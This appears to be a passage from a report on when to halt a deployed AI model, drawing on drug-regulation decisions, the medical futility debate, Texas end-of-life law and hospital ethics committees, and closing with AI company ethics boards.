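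This reasoning assumes that evaluators will learn something during the two weeks or engineers will repair something. If neither happens, the official faces the same 5 per cent at the end, and the suspension has only postponed the danger. *C* also falls less than it appears to if the temporary halt has permanent effects, which can happen when customers leave for good or an emergency service has no substitute for the model.

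The formula does not include who bears each loss. Suppose serious harm would be 99 times as bad for society as a needless halt, but the developer would bear the whole cost of the halt and only a twentieth of the harm. If the developer counted only its own losses, it would treat *L* as 4.95*C* and halt only once the probability of serious harm passed about 17 per cent, whereas the threshold for society as a whole is 1 per cent. The developer could therefore be honest about the evidence and still keep the model running when the public would want it halted.

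The calculation also requires a common scale for losses as different as deaths and interrupted work. It gives no special weight to the lack of consent from people living near the waterworks. And it treats *p* as a single number, which evaluators can rarely supply, partly because the probability of harm depends on how many people will try to misuse the model. If evaluators can only place *p* between 0.5 and 8 per cent, the first official would still continue, because the whole range is below that official's threshold of 10 per cent. The second official's threshold of 1 per cent falls inside the range, so that official cannot tell from the rule whether to halt.

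When nobody can justify a probability, statisticians can use the minimax rule, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Here it would require a halt whenever *L* is greater than *C*, however unlikely the harm, and few widely used frontier models could stay in service under this rule. Jeffrey thought minimax far too cautious as a general policy. He accepted that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but said nobody had explained when. It is plausibly wise when the harm would be both enormous and permanent, though someone would still have to judge which dangers qualify.

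### One drug, two decisions

Drug regulators regularly have to make such judgements, and they do not always agree. According to the European Medicines Agency (2010), the European Union authorised rosiglitazone (Avandia), a medicine for type 2 diabetes, in July 2000 for patients whose other treatments had failed or were unsuitable, then added several restrictions related to heart problems. The agency began a new review in July 2010, after further studies raised doubts about the drug's effects on the heart. American regulators were also examining it, largely on the basis of the same studies.

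On 23 September 2010, European and US regulators announced different decisions on the diabetes drug Avandia. The European Medicines Agency recommended suspending its authorisation, which would take it off the European market within a few months. The agency's expert committee believed that the benefits no longer outweighed the risks, according to the Belgian regulator, AFMPS (2010). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cited data suggesting a higher risk of heart attacks but kept the drug available to patients who could not control their blood sugar with other medicines. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA slaps more restrictions on Avandia, starting Nov. 18* reports that the FDA's advisers had voted two months earlier to keep it on the market, though most wanted further restrictions or warnings.

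The two decisions placed the burden of proof differently. The manufacturer GlaxoSmithKline's statement, *GSK regulatory update on Avandia following EMA and FDA reviews*, noted that the European suspension would last until convincing data identified a group of patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks. About 600,000 people in the United States were taking the drug, and The Hospitalist reported that they could continue if they acknowledged understanding the possible risk to the heart. New patients could start only if the closest alternative, pioglitazone, was unsuitable or had not worked well enough.

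In the formula's terms, the American restriction had a lower *C* because it spared patients who had no good alternative, but it also prevented less harm if the drug was dangerous. Different values may not fully explain the contrast, because the regulators also worked under different laws and may have read the studies differently. Still, evidence that a product increases a risk does not by itself determine whether to restrict or suspend it. The evidence can also change. In 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions after experts re-examined a major trial and did not confirm the increased risk of heart attack.

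The American decision relied partly on patients' informed consent, which is a much weaker reason to leave an AI model in service. A patient who chooses to keep taking a risky drug receives the benefit and mainly endangers herself, whereas a customer who chooses to keep using a risky model may mainly endanger other people.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

Settling some of the judgements before a case arises can limit disputes of this kind. The 1983 committee wanted agencies to write guidelines on which assumption to use when the science left several plausible, as with the effects of very low doses. According to the National Academies' *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), the guidelines were meant to keep individual assessors, or managers who already wanted a certain outcome, from making those choices case by case. Agencies could still depart from the guidelines on scientific grounds. The National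 Research Council's *Sustainability and the U.S. EPA* (2011) reports that a system of such default assumptions developed over the following years and that a 2009 review endorsed it.

Capability thresholds apply a similar idea to AI. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed an early scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Evaluators would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its research and development, and other developers would pause related work once they heard of the failure. The developers would then study the capability, add safeguards, and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett described several versions, from voluntary pauses backed by public pressure to pauses required by law.

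The scheme was mainly about developing models rather than halting deployed ones, and developers have since written their own thresholds instead. They usually respond to a crossed threshold by adding safeguards. But the proposal shows how many value judgements an automatic response can involve. Someone has to choose which capabilities count as dangerous, what result counts as failure, and how safe is safe enough to resume. Someone also has to decide whether a company whose model passed should have to pause because a competitor's model failed.

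The formula for halting can be used to work out the value judgement behind a threshold. A promise to halt when the probability of serious harm exceeds *t* makes sense only if *L*/*C*, the ratio of the loss from serious harm to the cost of a needless halt, is about (1 − *t*)/*t*. A developer that sets the threshold at 1 per cent is treating serious harm as 99 times as bad as a needless halt. A developer that sets it at 50 per cent, and so waits until harm is more likely than not, is treating the two as equally bad. Few people would defend that view if the harm were a biological attack, but a company could adopt it unintentionally by requiring strong evidence before it acts.

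Most developers' thresholds describe abilities or test scores rather than probabilities of harm. This makes the value judgement harder to see, because someone first has to estimate how much danger a given score represents. Vague words such as "significantly" also hide a value judgement. Doctors have had similar trouble with the word "futile", which can mean either that a treatment won't work or that it isn't worth giving.

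There are good reasons to make these judgements before a model is deployed. At that point nobody knows exactly which customers a halt would hurt or which contracts it would endanger, so people have less at stake when they discuss how much risk is acceptable. Outsiders can also criticise a published threshold before it is needed and later check whether the developer kept to it. A developer that sets its limit after seeing the test results can find a reason to put it just above the latest model's results.

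But a threshold chosen early can become outdated. Suppose a developer sets its limit at 10 per cent because it believes that *L* is nine times *C*. A year later, hospitals and emergency services depend on the model, and the loss from a needless halt has tripled. If the possible harm from the model has stayed the same, the formula gives a threshold of 25 per cent. If that harm has tripled too, because more people can misuse the model, the threshold is still 10 per cent. The developer has a strong incentive to notice the first change and overlook the second. It could reduce this risk by reviewing its thresholds on fixed dates, publishing its estimates of both losses, and refusing to raise the thresholds while a decision about a particular model is pending.

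## How medicine tried to define futile treatment

In the late 1980s, doctors began to argue over whether they could refuse a treatment because it was futile. Machines could keep dying patients alive long after any hope of recovery had gone, and some families wanted everything possible done. Patients had won the right to refuse treatment, but nobody had settled whether they or their relatives could insist on it. Many doctors hoped that a technical definition of futility would resolve this, because if a treatment was futile as a medical fact, they could stop it without having to argue that the patient's remaining life was not worth prolonging.

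A dispute of this kind reached a Minnesota court in 1991. Helga Wanglie, an elderly woman who depended on a respirator, was in a persistent vegetative state, in which she was awake at times but showed no awareness. According to the Center for Practical Bioethics' *The Case of Helga Wanglie*, her hospital asked the court whether its staff had to provide treatment that they considered of no benefit. The court sided with her husband and family, who wanted the treatment to continue. The respirator was moving air in and out of her lungs as intended, but the hospital and the family disagreed about whether this was worth doing for someone whose doctors did not expect her to become aware again.

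### Three meanings of futility

A treatment can fail at one goal and achieve another, so whether it is futile depends on the goal. Dialysis, for example, can clean a dying patient's blood without saving her life. Aghabarary and Dehghan Nayeri (2016), in *Medical futility and its challenges*, reviewed 89 articles and sorted the many definitions they found into three types.

| Type of futility | A treatment is futile if | Example |
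|---|---|---|
| Physiological | It cannot have the intended effect on the body | An antibiotic for a viral infection, or resuscitation of a patient whose heart muscle has ruptured |
| Quantitative | Its chance of success is very low, for instance below 1 per cent | Trying to save an elderly patient with end-stage liver disease and severe organ failure |
| Qualitative | It has the intended effect, but the effect is not worth having | Resuscitation that leaves the patient in a vegetative state |

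Doctors can establish physiological futility from evidence about how the body and the treatment work. Quantitative futility requires someone to decide how low a chance of success is too low, although using a number can make it look just as technical. Qualitative futility depends openly on what makes life worth living. Aghabarary and Dehghan Nayeri's examples include costly and potentially harmful chemotherapy that prolongs life by only two months. A patient whose first grandchild is due in six weeks might think those two months worth having.

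### A hundred failures in a row

Lawrence Schneiderman, Nancy Jecker and Albert Jonsen made the best-known attempt at a definition in 1990. They proposed that doctors regard a treatment as futile if their own experience, their colleagues' experience or published data showed that it had been useless in the last 100 cases. Under a second, qualitative test, a treatment was also futile if it merely preserved permanent unconsciousness or could not end the patient's dependence on intensive care. By this test, Helga Wanglie's respirator was futile even though it kept her breathing.

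A hundred failures do not prove that a treatment never works. Suppose it succeeds with probability *p* each time and the cases are independent of one another. The probability that it fails 100 times in a row is then (1 − *p*)^100. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with such a run at 95 per cent confidence, statisticians look for the value of *p* that would produce the run only 5 per cent of the time:

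(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05

Taking the hundredth root of both sides gives 1 − *p* ≈ 0.9705, so *p* ≈ 0.0295. A treatment that has failed 100 times in a row may therefore still work for up to about 3 per cent of patients. Doctors would need 299 failures in a row to bring the limit below 1 per cent.

Doctors who follow the rule could also abandon a treatment that saves some people. A treatment that saves 1 patient in 100 has about a 37 per cent chance of failing 100 times in a row. If doctors then withheld it from 1,000 similar patients, about ten people it could have saved would die.

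The calculation also assumes that the 100 earlier patients were like the current one. Doctors can get a closer match by counting only patients of the same age with the same illnesses, but then they may not find 100. Older cases also become a poor guide as medicine improves. Doctors once thought it futile to try to save babies born at 23 weeks, but some babies born that early now survive. Once doctors stop offering a treatment, they also stop collecting the cases that might show it has begun to work.

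The rule's defenders accept that it leaves some uncertainty, but argue that doctors can never be certain a treatment will fail, so the profession has to agree on how many failures are enough. They also point to the harm to patients for whom the treatment fails. Resuscitation can break ribs, and if it works once in 100 attempts, 99 patients go through it for nothing. This is a serious argument for setting a limit, but it depends on weighing one person's survival against 99 people's suffering. A patient who values survival more than a hundred times as much as avoiding the ordeal could reasonably want the attempt, and no medical evidence would show that she was mistaken.

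### Value judgements presented as medical facts

In *The Problem with Futility* (1992), Robert Truog, Allan Brett and Joel Frader argued that doctors who call a treatment futile often present a value judgement as a medical fact. *Futility as a Criterion in Limiting Treatment*, by Solomon, Lewis and colleagues, quotes the article's main objection to the concept of futility, that "its promise of objectivity can rarely be fulfilled".

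A doctor's choice of words affects how a family can respond. If a doctor tells them that a 2 per cent chance of survival does not justify the suffering involved, they can answer that their mother would have taken the chance. If the doctor says only that treatment is futile, they may think there is nothing to discuss. Veatch and Spicer, in *Physicians Should Not Be Allowed To Refuse to Treat*, argue that in virtually all disputes over so-called futile care, the two sides do not disagree about whether the treatment will have an effect. Aghabarary and Dehghan Nayeri also mention the worry that hospitals might call useful treatments futile to save money.

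In 1995 Baruch Brody and Amir Halevy asked whether any definition of futile treatment could meet doctors' needs. They thought it had to be precise, usable before treatment, acceptable to society and relevant to a reasonable number of cases. It also had to work without the agreement of the patient or family, since doctors hardly need a definition when everyone agrees. They examined proposals based on physiological effect, imminent death, an underlying fatal illness and quality of life, and concluded that none was adequate. The requirements are hard to meet together. Almost everyone can accept that doctors need not try to restart a ruptured heart, but few disputes involve such cases. A definition based on quality of life would apply to many more disputes, but people disagree about which lives are worth prolonging.

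Defenders of a broader definition replied that the physiological definition also involves a value judgement, because it treats an effect on the body as the goal of medicine. They pointed out that such an effect may not help the patient. Many specialists once recommended very strict control of blood sugar in type 2 diabetes, but large trials found that it made dangerously low blood sugar more common without reducing heart attacks and similar events. Doctors also used the drug erythropoietin to raise patients' red blood cell counts to normal, which caused strokes and heart attacks in some of them.

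These examples show that doctors should judge treatments by how much they help patients, but not that doctors should decide which outcomes a patient ought to value. The trials could settle whether strict treatment was worthwhile because nearly every patient wants to avoid a stroke. No trial could have settled the dispute over Helga Wanglie's respirator, because her doctors and her family wanted different things from it.

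The defenders also warned that without an agreed definition of futility, doctors would keep making these decisions using private ones. This is a good reason to publish standards, which patients and courts can examine. But a standard can describe a treatment as one that doctors think they should not give, without claiming that it cannot work.

### Two terms instead of one

In *An Official ATS/AACN/ACCP/ESICM/SCCM Policy Statement* (Bosslet, Pope and colleagues, 2015), five American and European critical-care societies reserved the word "futile" for treatments that cannot achieve their intended physiological goal, and said that clinicians should not provide them. They introduced the term "potentially inappropriate" for treatments that have some chance of achieving the effect the patient seeks, but that clinicians believe they should withhold for ethical reasons. When discussion cannot resolve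 a dispute over such a treatment, the societies recommend a formal process that includes review by the hospital.

The *Position statement of the Brazilian Palliative Care Academy* gives examples of strictly futile treatment, such as an antibiotic for an infection known to resist it, or resuscitation after massive bleeding that doctors know they cannot reverse. It calls giving such treatment both a technical and an ethical error. The American Thoracic Society's *Managing Requests for Inappropriate Therapies* gives examples of potentially inappropriate treatment, such as starting dialysis for a patient in a persistent vegetative state or continuing to ventilate a patient with widespread cancer. Helga Wanglie's respirator would fall into this second group. GeriPal, a website on geriatrics and palliative care, welcomed the new term "potentially inappropriate" as a move towards openness about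 the competing value judgements in these disputes.

Jecker objected that the narrow definition makes futility largely irrelevant, because doctors soon stop treatments that have no effect. She is probably right that few disputes will involve strictly futile treatment. But the narrow definition is easier to defend because it applies to so few cases, and it prevents doctors from claiming the same certainty in other cases.

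*Physicians' perspective on potentially non-beneficial treatment when assessing patients with advanced disease* points out that the 2015 statement did not specify how small a chance of success would make a treatment inappropriate. A year later, the ethics committee of one of the five societies tried to give more guidance. In *Defining Futile and Potentially Inappropriate Interventions*, Kon, Shepard and colleagues proposed that intensive care is generally inappropriate if doctors cannot reasonably expect the patient to survive outside an acute hospital, or if they cannot reasonably expect the patient's brain to recover enough for the patient to perceive the benefits of treatment.

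This is close to the qualitative test proposed in 1990. A treatment that failed that test was futile and doctors had no duty to offer it, but under Kon and colleagues' proposal, a family that disagrees is normally entitled to the full process before doctors withdraw treatment. The committee allowed for exceptions; for example, doctors might keep a woman with terminal cancer in intensive care for a few days so that she could say goodbye to a daughter travelling from far away.

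Kon and colleagues supported their definition with surveys, which found wide agreement within some groups but differences between groups. In three studies, more than 95 per cent of doctors said they would not want resuscitation or a ventilator if they had severe and lasting brain damage, such as a permanent coma. Among patients with chronic lung disease, 94 per cent said they would not want a ventilator in a permanent coma, compared with 58 per cent of homeless people. The committee left out research from Asia and the Middle East because people there tend to have different standards of futility.

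More accurate predictions would not end all disputes over futile treatment. Kon and colleagues report that doctors can predict the outcome of some conditions very reliably, but that their predictions for many patients are much less accurate and often too pessimistic. They also cite a study of patients' relatives, 32 per cent of whom would continue life support if a doctor put the chance of survival below 1 per cent, and 18 per cent if the doctor put it at zero. Some of these relatives may have distrusted the doctor, since 40 per cent did not believe doctors could accurately predict a zero chance of survival. Others may have thought it right to keep trying whatever the odds.

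### Whether the distinction has held

Even researchers who study futility have confused a low chance of success with none. For *Experts' attitudes towards medical futility* (2006), Bagheri, Asai and Ida surveyed 108 members of the Japan Association for Bioethics. About 65 per cent thought that doctors should judge only physiological futility and leave value judgements to patients. But the questionnaire defined physiological futility by the 100-case rule and described such a treatment as one that "would not work", although a treatment that meets the rule might still help 3 patients in 100.

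About three-quarters of those surveyed said that even when doctors judge a treatment physiologically futile, they should tell the patient or family and let the patient decide what to do next. The survey took place ten years before the societies' statement and only half of those approached replied, so it is weak evidence of opinion now. But it suggests that people may accept a technical category without accepting that it gives experts the final word.

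Some later writers have blurred the distinction again. *Admission to intensive care*, an article about very old patients, adopts Kon and colleagues' definition of a poor outcome and calls applying it a "specialist medical judgment". Doctors are the right people to predict whether a patient will leave hospital, but whether life in hospital is worth prolonging is a separate question, which the phrase makes sound like part of the prediction. *Perceived potentially inappropriate treatment in the PICU*, on intensive care for children, is more open about this, describing the judgement that treatment is potentially inappropriate as a perception that includes subjective values.

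In June 2026, a review by Monsalve-Morales, Echeverri-Hoyos and colleagues, *Clinical and Ethical Approaches to Medical Futility in End-of-Life Care*, found that researchers still had no shared definition of futility. It covered 36 studies of adults with terminal illness or limited life expectancy. The most common criterion, used in ten studies, was that a treatment had no expected clinical benefit. Eight studies used a poor physiological outlook or a low chance of survival, and six used clinicians' own perceptions of futility. Another six looked at decisions to withhold or withdraw life support, which show what doctors did but not what made the treatment futile. The studies rarely judged futility on physiological outlook or lack of benefit alone, and also included ethical considerations such as the patient's autonomy.

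More than 30 years after the 100-case proposal, researchers who write about futile treatment may still mean very different things by the term. The review does not show that the 2015 statement failed, because many of the studies are older than the statement and the reviewers did not compare practice before and after it. Many of the studies were also small or took place in a single hospital.

### From who decides to how to make policy

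Misak, White and Truog, three members of the group that wrote the 2015 statement, later argued that the debate had concentrated on the wrong question. *Medically Inappropriate or Futile Treatment* (2015) proposes asking how society can make policy that takes account of the many values in conflict, instead of who decides when to end a treatment. Truog was also one of the critics of 1992.

Misak and colleagues base their argument on pragmatism, a school of philosophy that judges beliefs, including moral ones, by how well they stand up to experience and argument. On this view, professional standards and doctors' judgement deserve serious weight because they draw on long experience of what happens to patients. But the standards may be wrong, and doctors may not notice what their profession takes for granted. Misak and colleagues therefore conclude that patients, families and the wider society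 must have ample opportunity to challenge the standards.

Asking only who decides creates a problem. If doctors always have the last word, they can impose their values on patients, and if families always have it, doctors may have to give treatment they believe is cruel. A policy that both groups helped to make, and can ask to change, avoids this problem and gives the losing side in a dispute a better reason to accept the result.

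A policy does not remove the need for someone to decide, because it cannot foresee every patient. Someone also has to apply it, sometimes when a patient is deteriorating and there is no time for a hearing. Bosslet and colleagues say that when time is short and clinicians are highly certain that a treatment is outside accepted practice, they may refuse it, but they should obtain as much oversight as the situation permits.

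### How far the comparison with AI holds

No published work appears to apply the medical definitions of futility to halting an AI model, so the comparison is only an analogy. The most useful practice to borrow is separating a few technical questions from the disputed ones and using different words for each kind.

The closest match to a futile treatment is a safeguard that cannot work. When Anthropic's filters did not run on contractors' conversations, they could not have blocked a dangerous request there. An evaluator can establish this without weighing losses or deciding how much risk is acceptable, and nobody has a good reason to keep relying on such a filter.

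In medicine, this kind of finding almost settles what to do, because a patient loses no physiological benefit when a doctor stops a treatment that has none. A purely technical finding can settle less about an AI model. Even if a filter is proven useless, halting the model would take away everything useful it does, and the developer might instead repair the filter within the hour or restrict only the users it failed to cover.

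A halt can be futile for one purpose and not for another. Deleting a model's downloadable weights from a website may deter casual users but cannot end all use, so anyone who calls the deletion futile should specify which goal they mean. Developers could also misuse technical language, as critics feared hospitals would. A company might call a restriction "technically infeasible" when it means "expensive". Its engineers are well placed to judge whether the restriction is possible, but not whether the public should bear a danger to save the company money.

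The comparison is weakest for the model's abilities, because doctors stop a futile treatment when it fails, whereas a dangerous model should be halted because it succeeds. A hundred failures are a good reason to stop a treatment, but they are much weaker evidence for keeping a model in service. If a model fails at an attack 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be almost 3 per cent per attempt, which would give an attacker a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Even at a rate of 0.1 per cent, an attacker would have about the same chance with 3,000 tries. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that nobody blocks the attacker, but software can repeat an attack far more often than a doctor can repeat a treatment on one patient.

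A dangerous model is more like a potentially inappropriate treatment than a futile one, because it may well work but some people think nobody should use it. But people in intensive care mostly disagree about whether an effect is good for the patient, while people arguing over a model may all agree that it is good for its users and disagree about how much danger others should bear for their sake.

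The overuse of antibiotics is a closer medical parallel. A patient with a cold may want an antibiotic and accept its side effects, but unnecessary use also helps bacteria become resistant, which endangers people who never took the drug. This case is still easier than most decisions about AI, because an antibiotic does nothing for a cold, so the patient loses little if the doctor refuses. A harder comparison is an antibiotic that would help one patient but make infections more dangerous for many others.

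Doctors can also usually ask what one person would want. They may disagree with the family about the answer, but the woman waiting for her daughter has a goal that helps them decide how long to continue treatment. A model with two million users has no equivalent of that patient. Some users could switch to another model in an afternoon, while an emergency call centre might need months. An authority could still make an exception for a stated purpose and a limited time, as doctors do, such as keeping the model available to call centres until they have a substitute. But it cannot let the call centres' wishes decide whether to halt the model, because they do not represent the people whose water supply is at risk.

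## How hospital ethics committees settle disputed treatment

When doctors and a family cannot agree about a potentially inappropriate treatment, many hospitals turn to a clinical ethics committee, which advises on, mediates or sometimes decides disputes about a patient's care. Its members usually include doctors, nurses, a social worker, a chaplain and someone trained in ethics or law, and some committees add a member of the public. Anyone treating the patient normally stays out of the review. In most hospitals a doctor, a nurse, the patient or a relative can ask for the committee's help. A hospital can also act before anyone asks. Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues (2013), in *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU*, tested having an ethicist step in when a patient's stay in intensive care had become unusually long.

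Committees differ most in their powers. Suppose a family wants dialysis to continue for a woman who has been unconscious for a month, and her doctors want to stop. An advisory committee may tell the doctors that stopping would be justified, but the doctors and family still decide. A mediating committee looks for terms both sides can accept, such as stopping if she has not woken after another week of dialysis. A committee with the power to decide can allow the hospital to stop even if the family still objects. One committee may take on all three roles at different stages, but relatives may speak less freely to a mediator who could later vote against them.

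### The 2015 procedure

The five critical-care societies that introduced the term "potentially inappropriate" also set out how hospitals should handle these disputes. The American Thoracic Society lists seven steps. A surrogate is the relative or other person who makes decisions for a patient who is unable to make them.

1. Clinicians bring in expert consultants before the formal procedure begins, and keep them involved throughout, to help negotiate an agreement.
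2. They tell the surrogate in writing that the procedure has begun, and explain its steps and timetable.
3. They obtain a second medical opinion on the patient's prognosis and on whether the treatment is inappropriate.
4. A hospital committee with members from several professions reviews the case.
5. If the committee agrees with the clinicians, they offer to look for another institution that will provide the treatment, and help to arrange the move.
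6. If no institution will, they tell the surrogate about the right to appeal to an independent body.
7. They carry out the result. If the committee or the appeal body sides with the surrogate, the clinicians provide the treatment or transfer the patient to someone who will. Otherwise they may withhold or withdraw it, and should provide good palliative care.

Clinicians may overrule a family only if negotiation has failed, no other provider will take the patient, and the family has lost an appeal or chosen not to make one.

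The second opinion covers both the patient's prognosis and whether the treatment is worth giving. Another doctor can check the prognosis against the patient's records and the results for similar patients. But if that doctor also thinks the treatment is not worth giving, this may only show that the two doctors have similar values. The committee and the outside appeal are better suited to judging whether the treatment is worth giving because they can include people who are not doctors.

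Some disputes do not need the full procedure because a law or public policy, such as the rules for allocating donated organs, already forbids the treatment or lets doctors refuse it. In these cases, according to Guideline Central's *Requests for Potentially Inappropriate Treatments In Intensive Care Units* (2015), clinicians should explain the rule and, if its meaning is uncertain, ask an expert to confirm their reading.

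When there is no time for every step and clinicians are considering refusing treatment immediately, the American Thoracic Society suggests they first ask themselves some questions. Are they certain that the treatment is outside accepted practice? Would they be willing to have an appeals board or court review their reasons in public? How would the decision affect the patient, the surrogate, the staff and the hospital? Could the patient's race, sex, social position or ability to pay be influencing them?

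A hospital may also have a good procedure and not use it. In a survey of 354 clinicians in Poland, included in the review by Monsalve-Morales and colleagues, most accepted futility guidelines in principle, but only 35.3 per cent used them.

### The Texas law

The Texas Advance Directives Act of 1999 allows a hospital to stop life-sustaining treatment against a family's wishes if a hospital committee agrees with the doctor that the treatment is medically inappropriate. The hospital must first continue treatment for a fixed period while staff look for another provider. Under Public.Law's *Tex. Health and Safety Code Section 166.045*, doctors and hospitals that follow this procedure face no civil or criminal liability and no discipline from licensing boards. Without this protection, a doctor with the committee's support might still continue treatment for fear of a lawsuit.

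In 2023 the state changed many of the details through the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to advance directives*.

| | Before the 2023 changes | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the committee meets | 48 hours | 7 days |
| Treatment after the committee's decision | 10 days | 25 days |
| Patients covered | Included patients who could speak for themselves | Only patients who cannot make decisions or communicate |
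| Medical records for the family | Current stay or last 30 days, whichever was shorter | Whole of the current stay |
| Report to the state | Not required | Required within 180 days of the notice |

The shortest time from first notice to withdrawal rose from 12 days to 32, unless the family agrees to an earlier meeting. The wait can be longer if a tracheostomy (a breathing hole in the neck) or a feeding tube might make another hospital more willing to accept the patient. If doctors can properly perform that procedure, the 25 days start only after they have done so.

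The family can now bring a lawyer, a doctor or other supporters to the meeting and explain why they want the treatment. They and the treating doctors must leave before the committee deliberates. The committee must then give its reasons in writing and list the hospitals that refused to take the patient, with any reasons the hospitals gave.

The legislature also forbade committees to judge a patient's quality of life, but told them to consider whether treatment would prolong the natural process of dying or cause severe pain "not outweighed by the benefit". The Act does not count a decision on these grounds as a judgement about quality of life. But committees cannot decide whether a benefit outweighs pain without valuing both, so they still make that kind of judgement.

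A family that loses can ask a judge to extend the 25 days. The judge may do so only after determining that there is a reasonable expectation of finding a doctor or hospital willing to provide the treatment in the extra time. The Act does not provide for the judge to review the committee's decision.

### Tinslee Lewis

The best-known challenge to the law concerned Tinslee Lewis, a baby at Cook Children's Medical Center in Fort Worth. She was born prematurely with a rare heart defect and had never left the hospital. The Texas Tribune (2020) reported that by age one she had had several open-heart operations and was on a ventilator under heavy sedation. Her doctors considered her terminally ill and wanted to stop life support, but her mother went to court to prevent it.

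Cook Children's Medical Center's *Brief in Response to Plaintiff's Request for Injunctive Relief* (2019) argued that the court could grant more time only if someone was willing to take over the patient's treatment. It also argued that the hospital was not acting for the state and so could not have violated her constitutional rights. The Texas Attorney General's *Brief of the State of Texas as Amicus Curiae* supported the family's request that the court declare the procedure in the state's own law unconstitutional.

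In July 2020 the Texas Second Court of Appeals sided with the family by two votes to one. According to Network for Public Health Law's *T.L. v. Cook Children's Med. Ctr*, the majority reasoned that most treatment decisions by private doctors are not acts of the state. But a doctor who consents on a child's behalf, against the parents' wishes, is using a power that traditionally belongs to the state alone, and the state may use it only with strict procedural safeguards. In the dissent, *T.L. v. Cook Children's Medical Center*, Gabriel (2020) did not think the hospital's treatment decision was an act of the state.

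The hospital appealed to the US Supreme Court without success, then pressed for a full trial. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported in 2021 that doctors had repeatedly testified that Tinslee Lewis had no chance of recovery and that each day was torture for her. She went home in April 2022. Texas Right to Life, an anti-abortion group that had campaigned for her, said her health had steadily improved, according to FOX 4's *Tinslee Lewis, at center of life support battle, leaves Fort Worth hospital*.

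She went home more than two years after the hospital had argued in court that it should be free to stop treatment. Her discharge does not prove that the doctors were wrong about her suffering, and a campaigning group is not a neutral source on her health. But if the hospital had stopped treatment when it argued the case, nobody would have learned that she could go home. A committee that approves withdrawal too readily will rarely discover its mistakes, because the patients die and their deaths seem to confirm the prognosis.

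### Judging one's own hospital's case

Critics of the Texas law object that a hospital committee is ruling on a dispute to which its own hospital is a party. Its members may work alongside the doctor whose decision they review, and the hospital may want to free an intensive-care bed or avoid the cost of a long stay. Even if members ignore these pressures, they may find it hard to convince the family that they did.

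Defenders of the committees can reply that members understand the medicine better than a judge would and can decide within days. The Act also bars the patient's own doctor from the committee during the review. The search for another hospital provides an outside check, because some other hospital ought to be willing to grant a family's reasonable request.

This last check is limited. Another hospital may refuse because it has no bed or doubts that anyone will pay, and the patient is responsible for the cost of the transfer. The list of refusals that families now receive should make it easier to tell these reasons from medical ones, but even many refusals are no substitute for a hearing. The independent appeal in the 2015 procedure answers the objection more directly, though it causes more delay.

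In England, courts settle unresolved disputes. Some hospitals have ethics committees, but they only advise. The Court of Protection hears cases about adults who cannot decide for themselves, and the High Court hears cases about children. The judge decides afresh whether a treatment is in the patient's best interests, whatever procedure the hospital followed. In *Aintree v James* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that those interests include the patient's social and psychological welfare, and that decision-makers should try to see the matter from the patient's point of view. However, English judges do not order doctors to give treatment that the doctors consider clinically wrong.

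In 2017, Great Ormond Street Hospital wanted to stop ventilating Charlie Gard, a baby with a rare genetic disease. His parents wanted to take him to the United States, where a doctor was willing to try an experimental treatment. The High Court ruled for the hospital in April, after hearing from a guardian who represented Charlie alone. A willing provider could have ended the dispute in Texas, but not in England, where the judge had to decide what was good for the child. The parents' appeals failed, but Charlie remained on the ventilator until July, which shows that an independent court can prolong treatment that doctors believe is harming the patient.

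### Evidence on consultation and on the Texas process

The strongest evidence about ethics committees concerns advice and mediation. Lawrence Schneiderman, who helped propose the 100-case rule, led a randomised trial in the intensive care units of seven American hospitals, published in 2003. When disputes about values arose, the researchers offered an ethics consultation in 278 cases and left 273 to usual care. The consultants discussed the medical facts and the patient's known or likely wishes, then helped people agree or find a way to deal with their disagreement, without imposing a decision.

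Death rates were similar in the two groups. Nanavaty's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial* reports that, among patients who died before leaving hospital, those in the consultation group had spent less time on life support.

| Average days, patients who died in hospital | Consultation | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| In hospital | 8.66 | 11.62 |
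| In intensive care | 6.42 | 7.86 |
| On a ventilator | 6.52 | 8.22 |
| Receiving artificial food and fluids | 7.36 | 8.38 |

The first three differences were statistically significant and the last was not. About 87 per cent of the doctors, nurses, patients and surrogates interviewed found the consultations helpful. The similar death rates are reassuring, since critics had feared that consultants would talk families into giving up on treatment.

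But counting fewer days as an improvement assumes that the extra days did the patients no good. The researchers did not know in advance which patients would die, and some families may have valued three more days. The trial also cannot show whether a committee should be able to overrule a family, because the consultants had no such power.

Evidence about the Texas process, which does give committees that power, is much weaker. The state began collecting figures only after the 2023 changes. Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025) records no reports from hospitals between 1 September 2023 and the end of that year. We can infer very little from this, because hospitals have 180 days to report a case and the first deadline did not fall until the end of February 2024.

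A post on a medical futility blog, *Texas Advance Directives Act* (2026), reports that later figures still show almost no hospitals using the process. It offers four possible explanations: hospitals may be settling disputes through better communication, families may be giving in because they expect to lose, doctors may be giving in to avoid a cumbersome procedure and bad publicity, or hospitals may not be reporting properly. We can't tell which is right from a count of formal cases. The first would be good news, but the second would mean that the law is affecting many families who never appear in the figures.

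Court records add little. In the Lewis case, the Texas Court of Appeals said it had considered the withdrawal of treatment under this procedure only once before, in a 2018 case involving the same hospital. *Going beyond “bad news”*, a surgical case report and literature review, advises against policies that let doctors act alone on a judgment that treatment is futile, unless someone collects the data needed to find and correct any harm. Texas let committees overrule families for more than twenty years before it required hospitals to report what happened.

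### Ethics boards at AI companies

Some technology companies have created bodies that resemble hospital ethics committees. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) examines how such a board could reduce the risks from a company's AI. Its examples show how much this depends on the board's membership, legal form, powers and resources.

Google's external council on advanced technology lasted about a week after the company announced it. Two of its eight members were controversial, and employees petitioned for their removal. Schuett and colleagues recommend that a company let people with enough time and expertise choose the first members of a board, and let the board choose its own later members. They also think a company should not be able to remove members because it dislikes their decisions.

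A board inside the company can more easily learn what is happening there, but senior managers can disband it, and its members may fear for their jobs. An external board is more independent but sees only public information and what the company chooses to share. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, is external. Meta funds a trust, which funds a separate company that employs the board's members under contract.

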